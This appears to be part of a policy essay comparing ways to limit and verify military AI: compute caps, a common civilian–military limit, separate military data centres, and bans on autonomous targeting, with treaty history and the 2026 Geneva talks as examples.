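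A cap on the size of training runs takes more work to verify. Under the approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors would first locate the chips and rule out sites too small to matter. The remaining sites would then have to show that they did not have enough unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden run. It is hard to decide which sites are too small because several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could be used together to train one model.

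Better algorithms would make both caps harder to enforce, since a developer could do the same forbidden work with fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. They are more confident about tracking new chips and controlling known sites, because governments could halt chip production at a handful of factories and inspectors could cut the power to a known site as a last resort.

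A cap also leaves each government free to decide how to use its chips. Suppose two countries may each have a million. If one gives 10 percent to its armed forces and the other gives 50 percent, the second country's military has five times as many chips as the first's, and neither country has broken the rule. Hospitals, universities and companies in both countries also have to compete for a fixed supply, which is a heavy burden to impose for a rule that limits military power only indirectly.

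Governments would also argue about the numbers, as they did over battleships. An equal cap would take away the leading country's advantage, and a cap that preserved the existing ratio would make the other country's disadvantage permanent. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan signed a treaty that limited their total battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. The ships were easy to count, but many in Japan resented the lower figure, and in 1934 the Japanese government gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

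### The same limit for civilian and military owners

If a cap exempted military work, or was stricter for it, owners would have a reason to label their workloads as whichever type faced the looser rule. The EU AI Act's military exclusion creates that incentive. A single limit for civilian and military work removes it. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty took this approach by applying the 150-kiloton limit for weapons tests to individual peaceful explosions.

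If every training run were limited to 10²⁶ operations, a run of twice that size would break the limit whether the model was for drug research or missile defence.

However, the Verifier would have to check military data centers as well as commercial ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting their proposed security devices to the chips in military centers. These centers could stay disconnected from all outside networks, and only brief, verifiable statements of compliance would leave the building. If the devices worked, an army could prove that it had kept to the limit without revealing what it had trained. But the devices would reveal nothing about a secret site where none were installed, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that fear of such sites could keep an AI race going.

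The army's three-day job on 64 chips would be legal because it would use less than 1/15,000 of the permitted amount. A common limit therefore makes sense if the main danger comes from the largest models, whoever owns them, but much less sense if governments are mainly worried about target recognition, which an army can get by adapting a model that is already legal.

Armed forces have strong reasons to refuse. They would have to let a rival's experts help design or inspect equipment in some of their most secret buildings. Devices that only report violations would leave a government free to stop reporting in a crisis. Aarne and Petrie describe stronger versions that would automatically block forbidden work, but few generals would want to depend on chips that might lock during a war.

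Companies might also object, because a firm that has never worked for an army would face the same limit as a weapons laboratory. Its government would lose tax revenue and perhaps a technological lead. By comparison, the nuclear explosions treaty made countries give up a few very large excavation projects, which hardly anyone missed.

### Separate sites for military work

Governments could instead agree to keep military computing out of civilian data centers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that armed forces' growing use of public cloud services and foundation models is making it harder to tell civilian assets from military ones. It recommends declarations that disclose military funding and commit to separating civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and money.

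This rule depends on purpose more than it seems to, because inspectors still have to recognise military work in a civilian data center. The most practical version would use the definition by user and bar armed forces and a published list of their contractors from holding accounts at declared civilian sites. Inspectors would check contracts, payments and network connections, which would catch an army that rented openly but could miss one that used a front company.

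Aarne and Petrie are unsure how much this gap would matter. They think governments may often trust their intelligence agencies to find the important military sites and not need to check civilian chips at all. But some dangerous military uses may not need a recognisable site. For those, they suggest that devices on civilian chips could try to block particular kinds of data, such as risky biological data, so that anyone who wanted to train on that data would have to use a supervised facility. This would work best for data with few ordinary uses, so it would not suit satellite images, which have far too many.

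Separation would also be expensive. Suppose an army needs 1,000 chips on most days but 10,000 during a 30-day crisis each year. If it can rent, it pays for the extra 9,000 only when it uses them. If it has to own them all, it uses on average only about 17 percent of its capacity:

(335 × 1,000 + 30 × 10,000) / (365 × 10,000) ≈ 0.17

An army might therefore agree to separation in peacetime and abandon it in a crisis. Cloud companies would lose a large customer, and commercial developers might have to maintain a second copy of each model for military use.

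Armed forces might also object that separate sites would show an enemy what to bomb. But separation would help civilian users of data centers. Iran said it struck Amazon's data centers to find out what military work they supported, and a cloud company that could credibly rule out such work would be harder to accuse. Separation may be worth more as protection for civilians than as a limit on military AI.

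### Bans on particular actions

A ban on an action applies regardless of who trained the model or where. If a treaty forbids weapons from attacking people without human control, a drone that does so breaks the rule even if its software began as a crop-counting program. The political scientists who predicted that limits on military AI would fail suggested that states regulate behaviour in this way instead.

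Governments have been discussing such a rule for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026, at the end of a week of talks in Geneva, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified, agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Under the compromise, the rules countries suggest over the next two years could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

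The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the outcome, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The members agreed to keep talking about conduct, and no country has to change how it uses a weapon.

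A binding ban would still be hard to verify. Wreckage can show what kind of drone carried out an attack, but usually not whether a person approved it. Investigators would need the drone's records, which its owner could withhold or alter. The treaty would also have to define how much human involvement counts as "control", even though it would not have to define "civilian". If one operator approves 600 targets in an hour, each gets six seconds, and two governments could easily disagree about whether that person was in control.

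Aarne and Petrie consider the idea, which they call speculative, that a drone's own chips could supply the proof, for instance by showing that its software requires human approval. Somebody would have to turn the legal rule into one a computer can check, and prevent the owner from replacing the chip once a war began. A general rule against military use would be even harder, because a chip can hardly detect that it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. Still, they think two rivals could keep up checks on their drones if both wanted them and each could respond in kind when the other stopped.

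The main drawback of such a ban is that a violation may be detected only after people have died. Until then, a state can build and train with any number of drones that could be used to break the ban. A limit on computing power could in principle give years of warning, though about a much less specific danger.

Armies also have a practical reason to refuse this ban. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that selects its own targets can carry on without the link. A government that kept the rule while its opponent broke it could lose battles and might be unable to prove the violation.

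States accept such bans more readily when they have little desire to do what is banned. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They announced no means of checking compliance, but neither leader had much to gain by handing that decision to a machine.
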